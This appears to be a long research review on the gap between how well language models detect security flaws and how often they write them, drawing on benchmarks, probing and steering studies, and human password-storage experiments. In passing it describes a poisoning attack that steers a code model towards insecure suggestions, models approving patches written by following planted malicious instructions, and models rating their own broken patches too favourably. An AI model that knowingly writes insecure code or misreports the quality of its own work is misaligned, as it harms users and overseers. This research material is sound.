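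Veracode labels the results with its own scanner, and it chose weaknesses that it says the scanner detects accurately. It checks that the functions compile but not that they work, so 62% is not the share that are both secure and correct. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode has an interest in raising the alarm because it sells tools to find and fix these flaws. Veracode's October announcement recommends a mid-priced model combined with its scanning over an unchecked frontier model, but presents no test of that combination. Still, the persistence of log injection is unlikely to be a quirk of the scanner, because CWEval's exploit tests also found it.

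### Finding known flaws and unknown ones

The clearest evidence that models are getting better at recognising flaws comes from 56 confirmed flaws that Belozerov and colleagues studied in developers' ChatGPT conversations. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected and repaired about half of them. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that by September 2025, detection and repair rates had both risen to about 75–80% with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

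Some of the rise in detection could come from the 2025 models reporting problems more readily, since they listed additional issues in every file. The repair rate is harder to inflate that way, because the model has to change the right code. Static scanners had already found all 56 flaws, so the test includes none that scanners miss.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 were tested in both this study and the CWEval comparison. GPT-4o missed about half of the known flaws, while GPT-5 missed 21%. On CWEval, about 30% of GPT-4o's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. The later model was therefore better at both finding and avoiding flaws, at least on these tests.

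Searching a large project for unknown flaws is much harder than reviewing a short snippet with a confirmed one. Echo, a security company, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

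Together, the models reported these 121 issues 143 times, or about 48 per model. Even if the projects contained no other flaws, the average model missed about 60% of them.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many issues all three models missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two models each found 48 issues at random among N, they would share about 48²/N. In Echo's results, pairs of models shared 7.7 issues on average, so N would be about 300, and all three models would have missed about 180.

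That number depends on unrealistic assumptions. If some flaws are easier for every model to find, the true total is higher. If the models searched different parts of the code, or if some of the 100 single-model findings aren't real, the total is lower. Some of the disagreement between models may also be due to chance, since the same model might find different flaws on a second run. Even so, models can find many flaws and still miss many others.

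Echo also tried to build working exploits for the 55 issues in established software that the models had rated High or Critical, and confirmed 31 at High severity. The models had overrated the other 24, including one that GLM-5.3 called Critical and that turned out to be Low.

### SQL injection, resource exhaustion and access control

Theori, which has its own security testing platform, looked at what coding agents get wrong when they build complete applications. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 28 applications, some from specifications, some from casual prompts and some by rewriting an old PHP codebase. Theori's scans returned 8,827 detections. After merging duplicates and building exploits to check the rest, the company was confident in 434.

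SQL injection and cross-site scripting barely appeared in Theori's tests. The agents used prepared statements, which keep user input separate from the database command, without being told to. The SQL injection result agrees with Veracode's and suggests that the gap has become small for a flaw that models have long been able to recognise. Theori didn't test older models in the same way, though, so its results don't show how fast this changed.

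The low number of cross-site scripting flaws seems to contradict Veracode's 18%. Much of the difference is probably because Theori's agents could choose their own frameworks, while Veracode's models had to complete one isolated function. Many web frameworks make inserted text harmless by default.

Resource exhaustion made up 21% of Theori's findings and appeared in nearly every project. Typical examples were missing rate limits and requests that could return an unlimited number of records. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says models do poorly here because they need information about how much traffic a service should handle, which is often missing from the code. That explanation is more convincing for a badly chosen limit than for a missing one, since almost any reasonable maximum would be safer than none.

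Access-control flaws that let a user reach someone else's data made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in a rewritten content-management system. Checking that a user owns a record is easy in one place, but a large application has to do it correctly in hundreds. These percentages are shares of the flaws found, not how often the agents got a check wrong. An agent with the same error rate everywhere would still leave more gaps in a larger application.

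### Why the two trends cannot be subtracted

Subtracting GPT-5's score for writing secure code from its score for finding flaws gives contradictory results, depending on which test of secure coding is used. GPT-5 found 79% of the known flaws in Belozerov and colleagues' study and wrote secure code for 70% of Veracode's tasks, which would put recognition nine points ahead. On CWEval, about 10% of its programs worked but were insecure, which would put writing about 11 points ahead if the rest were counted as secure.

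These figures are on different scales, as KAUGE's quiz scores and pass rates are. The 79% is a share of known flaws in C, C++ and C# snippets, Veracode's 70% is a share of tasks mostly in other languages, and the CWEval figure is a share of all programs. Echo's and Theori's counts have no comparable denominator, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contained.

Scores for writing secure code vary widely between tests, even for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was insecure in 8% of working programs in Rahman and colleagues' tests, 13% of all programs on CWEval, 30% of Veracode's tasks, and 72% of working programs in Wu and colleagues' study of difficult real vulnerabilities. A detection score of 80% would look impressive or mediocre depending on which of these results we compared it with.

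A trend in how well models review their own code would also be hard to interpret, because the mix of flaws changes as models get better at writing code. Suppose an older model writes 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and catches 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones when it reviews its code, or 78% overall. A newer model writes 10 easy flaws and the same 20 hard ones, and catches all of the easy flaws and 40% of the hard ones. The newer model writes fewer flaws and is better at catching both kinds, but its overall rate falls to 60% because most of the flaws it writes are hard to find.

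## Explanations for why a model writes a flaw it can spot

A model might leave out the overflow check before `malloc` because public C code usually leaves it out, because nobody asked for it, or because the model doesn't connect a familiar rule with the line it is writing. The model might also know less than its review suggests, either because reviewing code is easier than writing it or because the model calls almost any code vulnerable. Several of these explanations can be true at once. They make different predictions, but few experiments were designed to tell them apart.

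### Models imitate public code

A language model learns to write code largely by predicting how existing code continues. If most public programs omit a defence, the most likely continuation omits it too. The training data also contains security advisories, textbooks and code reviews, so a model could learn to describe a flaw from these texts and to reproduce it from public code. Whether it describes or reproduces the flaw would then depend on which kind of text the prompt resembles.

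If this is right, models from different companies should make the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same code. They seem to. At least 62% of the C programs in the nine-model analysis that Ghanem cites were vulnerable, with little difference between the models. Yan and colleagues found that all eight of their models wrote both common and rare types of weakness, which they attribute to shared limitations in "architectures or training data". If architecture is a cause, models built in the same way could share mistakes even if the data were better.

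Ghanem also describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Researchers added a handful of crafted files to a code-completion model's training data, and the files steered the model towards insecure suggestions. Insecure training examples can therefore cause insecure output, but the experiment can't show how much of the insecure code that models ordinarily write comes from such examples.

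If models imitate public code, they should also do worst where that code is worst. Blain and Noiseux argue that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards for `malloc`, and that models have learned to treat this pattern as correct. They add that a security reminder barely changed the results, and conclude that instructions can't override the habit. That can't be true of insecure code in general, because a one-sentence reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate in Wu and colleagues' tests. A better test of imitation would compare how often public code includes each of many defences with how often models write them.

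TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the scanning company Veracode, makes a similar argument about Java. Models wrote secure Java in under 30% of Veracode's tasks, which the article attributes to the large amount of Java code written before SQL injection was widely understood. It gives rates of 38% to 45% for Python, C# and JavaScript. These are presumably failure rates, because the article also reports that about 55% of all the code was secure. Java would then be much worse than the other three languages. Its age could explain the gap, but so could the design of its libraries. Library design made a large difference between Go and Python on CWEval.

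Imitation alone less easily explains why SQL injection nearly disappeared from the applications that Theori tested, because old programs that paste user input into database commands are still public. Newer public code may have outweighed them, or later stages of training may have changed how models write these commands.

Models may also write fewer defences than people do. Livshits describes a study by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o's C solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles had 11.2% more security issues than human solutions, and its implementations of standard algorithms had 7.1% more. The differences are small, but a model that only reproduced human habits would probably do no worse than the humans.

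### Requests and training reward working code

Developers rarely mention security when they ask for code, and training may omit it too. If training rewards a model for passing functional tests, a vulnerable program scores as well as a secure one, and a program whose security check rejects a legitimate input scores worse.

If models write insecure code because the prompt doesn't ask for security, then asking for it should improve the code without teaching the model anything new. The security reminder in Wu and colleagues' study did improve GPT-5.6 Sol's code, but nearly half of the model's working programs were still vulnerable, so the missing request is only part of the problem.

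Evidence about training is thinner, because the large AI companies publish little about what they reward. TechRadar's article raises the possibility that OpenAI tuned its GPT-5 reasoning models on secure code or taught them to weigh security. In experiments on small open models, training for security has reduced the share of programs that work. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeCoder's training cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's CWEval programs that worked from 40.5% to 8.8%, an even larger loss than Peng and colleagues found.

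Patir and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why training models to write secure code disappoints. Training on secure examples can teach a model to prefer code that looks secure, and rewarding it for avoiding a scanner's warnings can reinforce any flaws the scanner misses. They propose training examples that pair a specific attack with the smallest edit that stops it without breaking the functional tests. These examples are harder to produce than lists of rules, and Patir and colleagues have not yet tested whether they work better.

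### The model doesn't notice that a rule applies

A model can have learned that file names need checking and still not use that knowledge when asked for a function that unpacks an archive. If so, pointing to the relevant weakness should help more than general advice, and irrelevant advice should do little. Yan and colleagues' hint experiment fits this explanation well. When GPT-4o's own list of likely weaknesses included the right one, the flaw almost disappeared from its SeCodePLT programs.

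This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because a general reminder tells the model that security matters but may also make it look for risks it would otherwise have missed. A clean test would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a general reminder and once with a prompt that names the weakness. If the reminder is enough to prevent a flaw, the model can find the relevant rule once it looks, but if only the more specific prompt works, it needs help finding the rule. The specific prompt would also have to leave the code working, which it often did not on BaxBench.

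In some cases, the model clearly noticed the security problem but still wrote insecure code. Models sometimes name a vulnerability in their reasoning traces before delivering code that contains it, and in KAUGE's header example, the model added a validation check that did nothing to prevent the attack.

In Patir and colleagues' quiz, models did worst on questions about why breaking a CERT rule creates a vulnerability, which may help explain the useless checks. A model that can state the rule "validate input", but not why a particular parser or system command is dangerous, may validate the wrong thing. It would then be misleading to describe the flaw as a failure to apply a known rule, because the model's knowledge of the rule was incomplete.

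### Reviewing finished code is easier than writing it

A model reviewing code can see the whole program, and being asked to review it is a hint that it may have a flaw. When writing code, the model has to consider security without being prompted while also making the program work.

Livshits points out that most language models write code from beginning to end, a token at a time, so they have only a partial program while they write. If a finished program reads a user's text and never makes it safe, that is a flaw, but in a partial program it isn't one yet, because a later line might still make the text safe. Livshits hopes that diffusion models, which revise all parts of a text together, will make it easier to enforce security rules over a whole program.

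This argument applies to some flaws better than others. The overflow check has to come before the multiplication in the `malloc` line, so a model writing that line already has enough information to notice that the check is missing. Similarly, a database command built from raw input is unsafe as soon as the program runs it. Reasoning models also weaken the argument, because they usually write a full draft before answering. In *SecReason*, they delivered hundreds of programs whose flaws were already visible in the draft.

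If the hint in the question helps models spot flaws, they should spot fewer when the question reveals less. Khoury and colleagues' conversations with ChatGPT suggest this happens, since it called the zip program secure until they named the attacks. But a hint isn't always enough. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) told models which weakness to look for, described it, and showed them two vulnerable and two safe examples, yet most of the models did no better than guessing.

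Qwen2.5-Coder 7B called 23% of the vulnerable programs vulnerable and 24% of the safe ones. When the same model wrote code for a separate set of tasks, CodeQL found no main weakness in 76.8% of its programs. The two percentages measure different things, and CodeQL misses many flaws, but a model with no measurable ability to review code can't be better at reviewing it than at writing it. So reviewing is not easier for every model, at least when the answer must be a bare yes or no.

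### The model flags nearly everything

If a model flags flawed code only because it calls all code vulnerable, it isn't recognising the flaws, and there is no gap to explain. GPT-4o called nearly all code vulnerable in CoV-Eval's main detection test. In Yu and colleagues' test, an unspecified Claude model did barely better than chance, flagging 63% of the vulnerable programs and 57% of the safe ones.

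A general tendency to flag code as insecure can't be the complete explanation. GPT-4 in Gong and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o when it reviewed its own code in CoV-Eval, both flagged vulnerable programs much more often than safe ones. Such a tendency also can't explain why reminders help programs pass exploit tests.

Overflagging therefore affects how large the gap looks more than whether it exists.

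### Probing code models for security

Some researchers have looked for the missing knowledge inside the models. For each token a model reads or writes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a program is vulnerable. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer, regardless of how the model answers when asked.

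Yu and colleagues trained one such probe for each of nine weakness types, using pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs. When a probe detected a risk as the model wrote, their system added a correction to the activations before the next token, using directions that separate vulnerable from safe code. The table compares the accuracy of a yes-or-no question with that of the probe. It also shows the share of generated programs in which CodeQL found no main weakness, with and without the best of four kinds of correction.

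| Model | Accuracy: question | Accuracy: probe | Secure programs: no steering | Secure programs: best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 69% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 79% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 82% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have precise internal knowledge of vulnerabilities that ordinary questions don't elicit. But their comparison between probes and questions favours the probes, because each probe was trained on roughly 50 to 150 labelled programs, while the question came with four examples. When questioned, the 14B model also lost accuracy because about a quarter of its answers were in an unusable format.

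A probe may succeed by relying on something that merely correlates with vulnerability, so its success doesn't show that the model treats the code as vulnerable. Many fixes add a condition, for example, so a probe could learn to detect an extra `if`. Researchers could test this by adding useless checks to vulnerable programs and seeing whether the probe then classifies them as safe. Even a probe that does track vulnerability shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it when choosing the next line.

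Steering can show whether a direction in the activations affects the code, and in the 7B model it did. Applying the correction only when the probe detected a risk worked better than applying the same type of correction all the time: 84.3% of the programs were secure instead of 81.7%, and the model solved 82.0% of standard coding problems instead of 77.0%. This suggests that the probe's signal was useful while the model was still writing. But the 14B model, which had the most accurate probe, gained less than one percentage point. It had less room to improve, though CodeQL still found weaknesses in over a tenth of its programs.

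Wendlinger and colleagues make the stronger claim that code models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while they write them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of secure and insecure programs as options A and B, and recorded its activations after each possible answer. They then calculated a "security direction", the average difference between the activations for secure and insecure answers. Directions from Python, C++ and Java examples were similar, and the activations also grouped some types of weakness together, such as memory errors and unsafe deserialisation.

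A token-by-token comparison of two password functions was meant to show this awareness. The activations pointed towards security in the function with proper hashing and away from it in the one that used MD5, an outdated hash function. The contrast is striking, but one pair of functions can't support the word "often". Timing is also a problem, because the activation at the token `md5` exists only once that token is in the text. It can show that the model registers the choice as insecure afterwards, but not whether there was a warning beforehand, which is what matters for explaining why the model wrote it.

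Adding the security direction during generation had a modest effect on CWEval, where exploit tests judged the result.

| Model | Joint pass rate: no steering | Joint pass rate: steered | Secure among working: no steering | Secure among working: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 16.8% | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8% | 20.1% | 40% | 49% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.0% | 20.1% | 47% | 52% |
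| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 18.9% | 42% | 47% |

The last two columns are joint pass rates divided by pass rates. With steering, about half of the working programs were still vulnerable. If the models had all the necessary knowledge and merely failed to use it, we might have hoped for a larger improvement, although adding one fixed vector to a single layer is a crude way to get them to use it.

The models probed and steered in these two studies are all small and several generations old. Wendlinger and colleagues expect larger models to have similar internal structure, but they didn't test any. The studies support the idea that some security information is available to the models but underused. They don't show whether the cause is imitation, training rewards or a failure to notice the flaw.

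### When people are told to store passwords securely

Programmers also leave out defences they know about. The best-known evidence comes from University of Bonn experiments on password storage. A program should hash passwords rather than store them as readable text. Hashing converts each password into a value that is hard to reverse. The program should also add random data, called a salt, so that identical passwords produce different values.

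Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration code for a social network. They told half to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming tools. Nobody in the second group stored the passwords securely. One student in that group rated their knowledge of password storage at seven out of seven but stored the passwords as plain text. A student in the first group who rated their knowledge at two scored six out of seven for security.

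*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) quantifies the effect in an extended study with 40 students. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 14 tried and 12 at least hashed them. Of the 20 who were not told, two tried and neither succeeded.

Many of the students said they would have been more careful for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers. Once again, asking for security made a statistically significant difference, while paying €200 instead of €100 did not. When freelancers delivered plain-text storage, the researchers asked them to make it secure, but the results were still often poor. MacSurfer's *Study shows programmers will take the easy way out* lists the 43 storage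 methods the developers chose. Only 12 were PBKDF2 or bcrypt, the two it describes as secure, and eight were Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

As with language models, asking people only for working code tends to produce code that works but isn't secure, and explicitly asking for security helps but doesn't guarantee a good defence. Something like the recognition-generation gap also appeared in a pilot for the first student study. After finishing the task, participants answered survey questions about secure password storage, and some of those who had not been told about security went back and added it.

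In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a separate study of developers, participants who had to write a specification first, a human counterpart to a threat model, stored passwords slightly more securely. Overall, only 38% hashed the passwords and 14% salted them, but some recognised the threats when they had time to reflect.

The causes may be quite different, though. Eight of the 20 students who were not told about security didn't know that hashing and salting mattered, so their problem was partly a lack of knowledge. Others said that security wasn't part of the task or that function came first. A person has limited time and may reasonably leave security to a colleague, whereas writing an extra line takes a model very little compute.

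People and models may also respond to different cues. The project files given to the first 17 freelancers imported two Java security libraries by mistake. The freelancers in this group who weren't given a security instruction did not act on this cue, whereas changing the imports can noticeably alter what a model writes. The password experiments also all concern one well-known weakness with a standard fix, so they don't show how people would handle the range of flaws in CWEval or BaxBench.

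### The 2021 Codex paper and its definition of misalignment

In AI research, a model is misaligned if it does something other than what its users or developers want. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the original Codex, an early OpenAI code model, arguing that it was better described as trying to continue its prompt in the style of its training data than as trying to help the user. They predicted that it would therefore follow insecure code with more insecure code, even when it could write something better.

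One definition of misalignment is meant to be testable without settling whether a model has intentions. Under this definition, a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, provided that it can produce A and can tell whether the user wants A or B. A model "can" do something in this sense if a better prompt, a small amount of extra training or a change to its internals would bring out the ability.

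The experiment used 158 short programming problems. Before each one, Codex saw three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly wrong solutions, or none. The errors were the kind found in ordinary code, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex wrote more bugs after the faulty examples than after the correct ones, and the difference was greater for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

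Codex's good results after correct examples showed that it could write better code. Chen and colleagues partly assumed that it could also tell what the user wanted, because they thought a little training would teach it to recognise the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the faulty examples had confused the model, because public code is full of similar mistakes.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used ordinary bugs, so it didn't test the prediction about security, and Codex lacked the instruction-following training that later assistants receive. The gap was wider in larger models, but that finding has not carried over to security in any simple way, since recent flagship models more often write code that is both secure and working on CWEval than their predecessors did.

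### Is insecure default code misalignment?

For some tasks, insecure code seems to meet the 2021 definition. Nearly all developers would prefer a secure program to a vulnerable one that does the same job. When adding one sentence to the prompt makes GPT-5.6 Sol write the secure version, the model could evidently write it already. It can presumably tell an ordinary request from one for a deliberately vulnerable program, such as WebGoat, a Java application used in security training. Reminder experiments don't test this last condition, but it isn't hard for a current model to meet.

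A high detection score alone wouldn't show that a model is misaligned, because the definition also requires that the model be able to write the better program. Models often fail to repair a flaw even when the prompt names it. A model that still writes the flaw after a reminder, a named weakness and a suggested fix may lack the skill to avoid it. If the specification doesn't identify which data is private, the model can't determine what the user would prefer. Neither failure counts as misalignment under this definition.

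A broader objection is that the definition covers too much. It counts a model as misaligned if some prompt would have produced a better result, whether the model followed its training towards code that merely works, overlooked a risk, or made an occasional slip. By the same standard, a student who knew how to hash passwords but forgot to do it would be misaligned with the person who set the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their definition had problems and did not present it as final.

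Wendlinger and colleagues say that "non-optimal alignment" may explain the mismatch between a model's internal security signals and its insecure output. They suggest that a model may give more weight to continuing a text coherently than to making the code secure, which is close to the 2021 argument. Their steering results also fit the definition's broad sense of ability, which counts a model as able to do better if changing its internals improves its output. But the gains were modest, so they show this ability for only a small share of the programs.

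The label is reasonable for flaws that disappear after a general reminder, as long as it doesn't suggest that the model meant to write them. It also implies that, for those flaws, developers should work on what models do by default before teaching them more security rules. Chen and colleagues proposed changes of this kind: removing insecure code from the training data, labelling the data by quality so that a model could be asked for good code, and rewarding code that human reviewers, helped by automated tests and formal verification, judged correct and helpful.

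## How to measure the gap and what a detection score shows

Measuring the gap requires labels that don't depend on the reviewer, safe programs for comparison, and reviews of the model's own code. Most experiments on the gap lack at least one of these, but a single experiment can include all three, using tasks and tests from existing benchmarks.

### One model writes, then reviews

The experiment has five steps.

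1. Choose coding tasks that come with functional tests and exploit tests, such as the 119 in CWEval.
2. Give each task to one model several times under a neutral prompt. Ten samples per task would produce 1,190 programs.
3. Run the functional tests and set aside the programs that don't work. Attack the rest, and label a program vulnerable if any attack succeeds and safe if none does.
4. For every working program, safe or vulnerable, open a fresh session of the same model and ask for a security review. The session must not contain the test results or the conversation in which the model wrote the code.
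5. Compare the verdicts with the labels.

The labels that mark code as vulnerable have to come from a source other than the review being scored. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models each wrote three scripts, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code then listed up to five vulnerabilities per script. This imitates what a non-expert user might do, as the study intended, but without an independent test nobody can count the agent's misses or false alarms.

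For 100 working programs, the invented numbers from the first section give this table.

| | Flagged in review | Passed in review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No attack succeeds | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The gap is the 32 programs in which the model wrote a flaw and later flagged it. As a share of all programs, this is v × h, or 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The eight vulnerable programs that passed the review are not part of the gap, because the model did not recognise their flaws.

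Some of the 32 flags may be luck. The reviewer also flagged 30% of the safe programs, and a reviewer that flagged 30% of all programs at random would catch 12 of the 40 vulnerable ones. Subtracting those 12 leaves 20. The general formula is v(h − f). A study should report this more cautious estimate next to the 32. It should also check a sample of the 18 apparent false alarms by hand, since a program that resists the attacks may have a flaw that no test covers.

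### The same hit rate with different false-alarm rates

Balanced accuracy averages the share of vulnerable programs that a reviewer flags (h) and the share of safe programs that it passes (1 − f), which gives (h + 1 − f)/2. Random guessing scores 50% on average, regardless of how often the guesser answers "vulnerable" or how many of the programs are vulnerable.

With h = 0.80 and f = 0.30, balanced accuracy is 75%, so the reviewer can usually tell vulnerable programs from safe ones. If f were 0.75, the reviewer would flag 45 of the 60 safe programs and balanced accuracy would be 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The top-left cell would still contain 32 programs, but the cautious estimate of the gap would fall from 20 to 2.

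Real models can have false-alarm rates this high. *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?* (Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on 800 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable and 100 labelled safe. Llama 3 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable functions, but also 75% of the safe ones. Codestral had the lowest hit rate, 83.2%, but its false-alarm rate was 58%, so its balanced accuracy is the highest of the three. It is about 63%, compared with 61% for Llama 3 and 56% for DeepSeek R1.

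The models also had to choose the type of weakness from a list of eight. They chose correctly for only 16% to 17% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The functions came from a dataset called Big-Vul, and errors in its labels may partly explain the low scores. Ding, Fu and colleagues (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024) cite a manual check in which only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul really were.

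### Open and leading questions

An open question asks for a review without suggesting what is wrong, while a leading question names the weakness that the task targets. Researchers should ask the model both questions about every program, in separate sessions. The difference in detection scores shows how much the hint contributes. Asking the leading question only about vulnerable programs would give away the answer.

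Even small changes in wording can change the results. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with either reassuring or alarming information around it. They varied how the prompt framed the task, what an earlier scan had supposedly found, and whether the code's author was described as a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Average susceptibility, which they based on how far the hit and false-alarm rates moved, was 33.2% for the framing, 23.5% for the earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author description.

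The alarming prompts raised the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by nearly the same amount, so they made models more likely to call code vulnerable but no better at telling which code was. Models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw, although a ten-word limit on explanations may have hidden some correct analysis. The study's neutral prompt is a reasonable template for an open question: "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable."

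When a model reviews code for security, its scores can also reflect how untidy the code is. To control for this, Rahman and colleagues have a model score each token of a program twice, once under a security-review instruction and once under a style-review instruction. They then subtract the style score from the security score, and the difference should reflect security concerns.

### Who wrote the code, and where the model reviews it

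*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewing code in a fresh session with reviewing it in the session that produced it, a comparison missing from the repair-loop experiments. Models wrote patches for real software projects and rated how likely each was to be correct. In a fresh session, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in its next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response.

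The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so where the code appears in the conversation seems to matter more than a statement about who wrote it. These ratings concern whether patches work, so the size of the drop may differ for security flaws. In one set-up of a separate security test, however, models were five times as likely to approve a patch written by following malicious instructions planted in the project.

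A fresh session is therefore better for measuring what a model can recognise. The model may do worse in the kind of session a coding tool uses, so anyone predicting the tool's performance should repeat the review there.

The review prompt should not mention an author, because Shahriar and colleagues found that a description of the author's standing can shift the verdict. The code itself may still reveal its origin, since *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports that a classifier can tell machine-written code from human code mainly by its size, structure and scaffolding. Researchers could disguise the code by renaming variables and removing comments, but such edits can also change a model's verdict, so they would have to edit every program in the same way.

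The model should also review programs that people and other models wrote for the same tasks. If h and f are both lower on its own code, the model may need stronger evidence before it flags that code. If h is lower and f is not, it may be worse at detecting its own mistakes. Both sets of programs should contain similar flaws, because one author's mistakes may be easier to detect than another's.

### Crediting only the right flaw

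A model that flags a program for a nonexistent SQL injection has not recognised a real path traversal. Each successful exploit test identifies the flaw that the review should mention, so a study can report two hit rates, one counting programs flagged for any reason and one counting only those whose review describes the right flaw. If the reviews described the right flaw in 24 of the 32 flagged programs, the gap would be 24 in 100 on the stricter count.

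The false-alarm rate should be handled the same way. On the stricter count, a review of a safe program is a false alarm only if it claims the program has the weakness that the tests rule out. A warning about something else may be correct, so it has to be checked separately. The grader should accept an accurate description of the flaw even if the CWE number is wrong, because CWE categories overlap.

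### Intervals and repeated tasks

With 40 vulnerable and 60 safe programs, the estimates are rough. Standard 95% intervals run from about 65% to 90% for the hit rate and from 20% to 43% for the false-alarm rate. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the programs were independent, and ten programs written for one task often share a flaw.

A better method resamples whole tasks. The researchers draw 119 tasks at random from the 119, allowing repeats, and recalculate h − f from all the programs for those tasks. They repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two review prompts, they should calculate the difference in h − f between them in each draw, so that an unusually hard set of tasks affects both equally.

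Sampling several programs per task also lets us compare safe and vulnerable versions of the same function, since a model will often write both. Comparing verdicts within a task gives no credit to a reviewer that flags every program that handles file uploads. But this comparison excludes tasks where every version is vulnerable, and the habit of writing insecure code may be strongest on those tasks, so the full table is still necessary.

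### Reviewing only the failures

Blain and Noiseux's experiment has no false-alarm rate because they returned only programs proven vulnerable to the models. Adding safe programs from another source would allow them to measure one, but a sample made up of a model's failures has other problems.

A sample of a model's own failures over-represents the flaws the model handles badly. A model that almost never writes code open to SQL injection will have hardly any such cases in its sample, even if it would spot every one in someone else's code. Its hit rate on its own failures may therefore understate how many kinds of flaw it can recognise. The labelling method can also raise the rate if, for example, the sample contains only flaws proven by a solver and these are easier to spot than others.

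Distinguishing habits from slips also requires looking at the successful attempts as well as the failures. Suppose models A and B both write vulnerable programs in 40% of attempts. Model A writes the flaw every time on 40% of the tasks and never on the others, while model B writes it in four out of ten attempts on every task. If both later flag 80% of their vulnerable programs, they have the same gap, 32 in every 100 attempts. But B has shown that it can write the defence for every task without being reminded, while A has shown this for only 60% of them.

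The hit rate (h) is the share of a model's insecure programs that it recognises as insecure. It doesn't measure how often the model writes insecure programs (v). With h = 0.80, the gap is 32 programs in 100 if v is 40%, but only four in 100 if v is 5%.

### Unstable verdicts and wrong reasons

Older detection tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why researchers stopped relying on a single yes-or-no score. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced SecLLMHolmes, a set of 228 test programs, and tested eight models on it, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. At best, GPT-4 judged 43 of 48 short hand-written programs correctly.

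The individual answers were less reassuring. One C program converts special characters for display on a web page, using a buffer with four bytes for each input character. An ampersand becomes five characters, so an input full of ampersands overflows the buffer. A coding version of PaLM 2 labelled this program vulnerable in nine of ten identical runs. One of those nine answers falsely claimed that the program didn't check the length of its input. The answer that labelled the program safe claimed that a counter kept every write inside the buffer.

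GPT-4 was also inconsistent. With one prompt, it found the flaw in this program in six of ten runs, and in eight of ten at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. A single review per program can misrepresent a model's ability to find flaws, so the paired experiment should repeat each review.

Superficial changes to the code also affected the verdicts. Adding a harmless use of `strcat`, a C function known for overflows, made GPT-4 call code vulnerable. In tests that changed names or added library functions, the changes led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for PaLM 2, although Ghanem attributes both figures to GPT-4.

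### Telling a flawed function from its patched twin

A reviewer that understands a flaw should flag the flawed function and pass the repaired version. Ding and colleagues built this test into PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ functions, by pairing flawed functions with their repaired versions. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model can't succeed by recognising the general type of code.

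GPT-4, reasoning step by step, judged both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly in 12.94% of pairs. It flagged both as vulnerable in 54.26%, passed both in 24.47%, and flagged only the patched version in 8.33%. Random guessing got 22.70% of pairs right, and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not outperform it.

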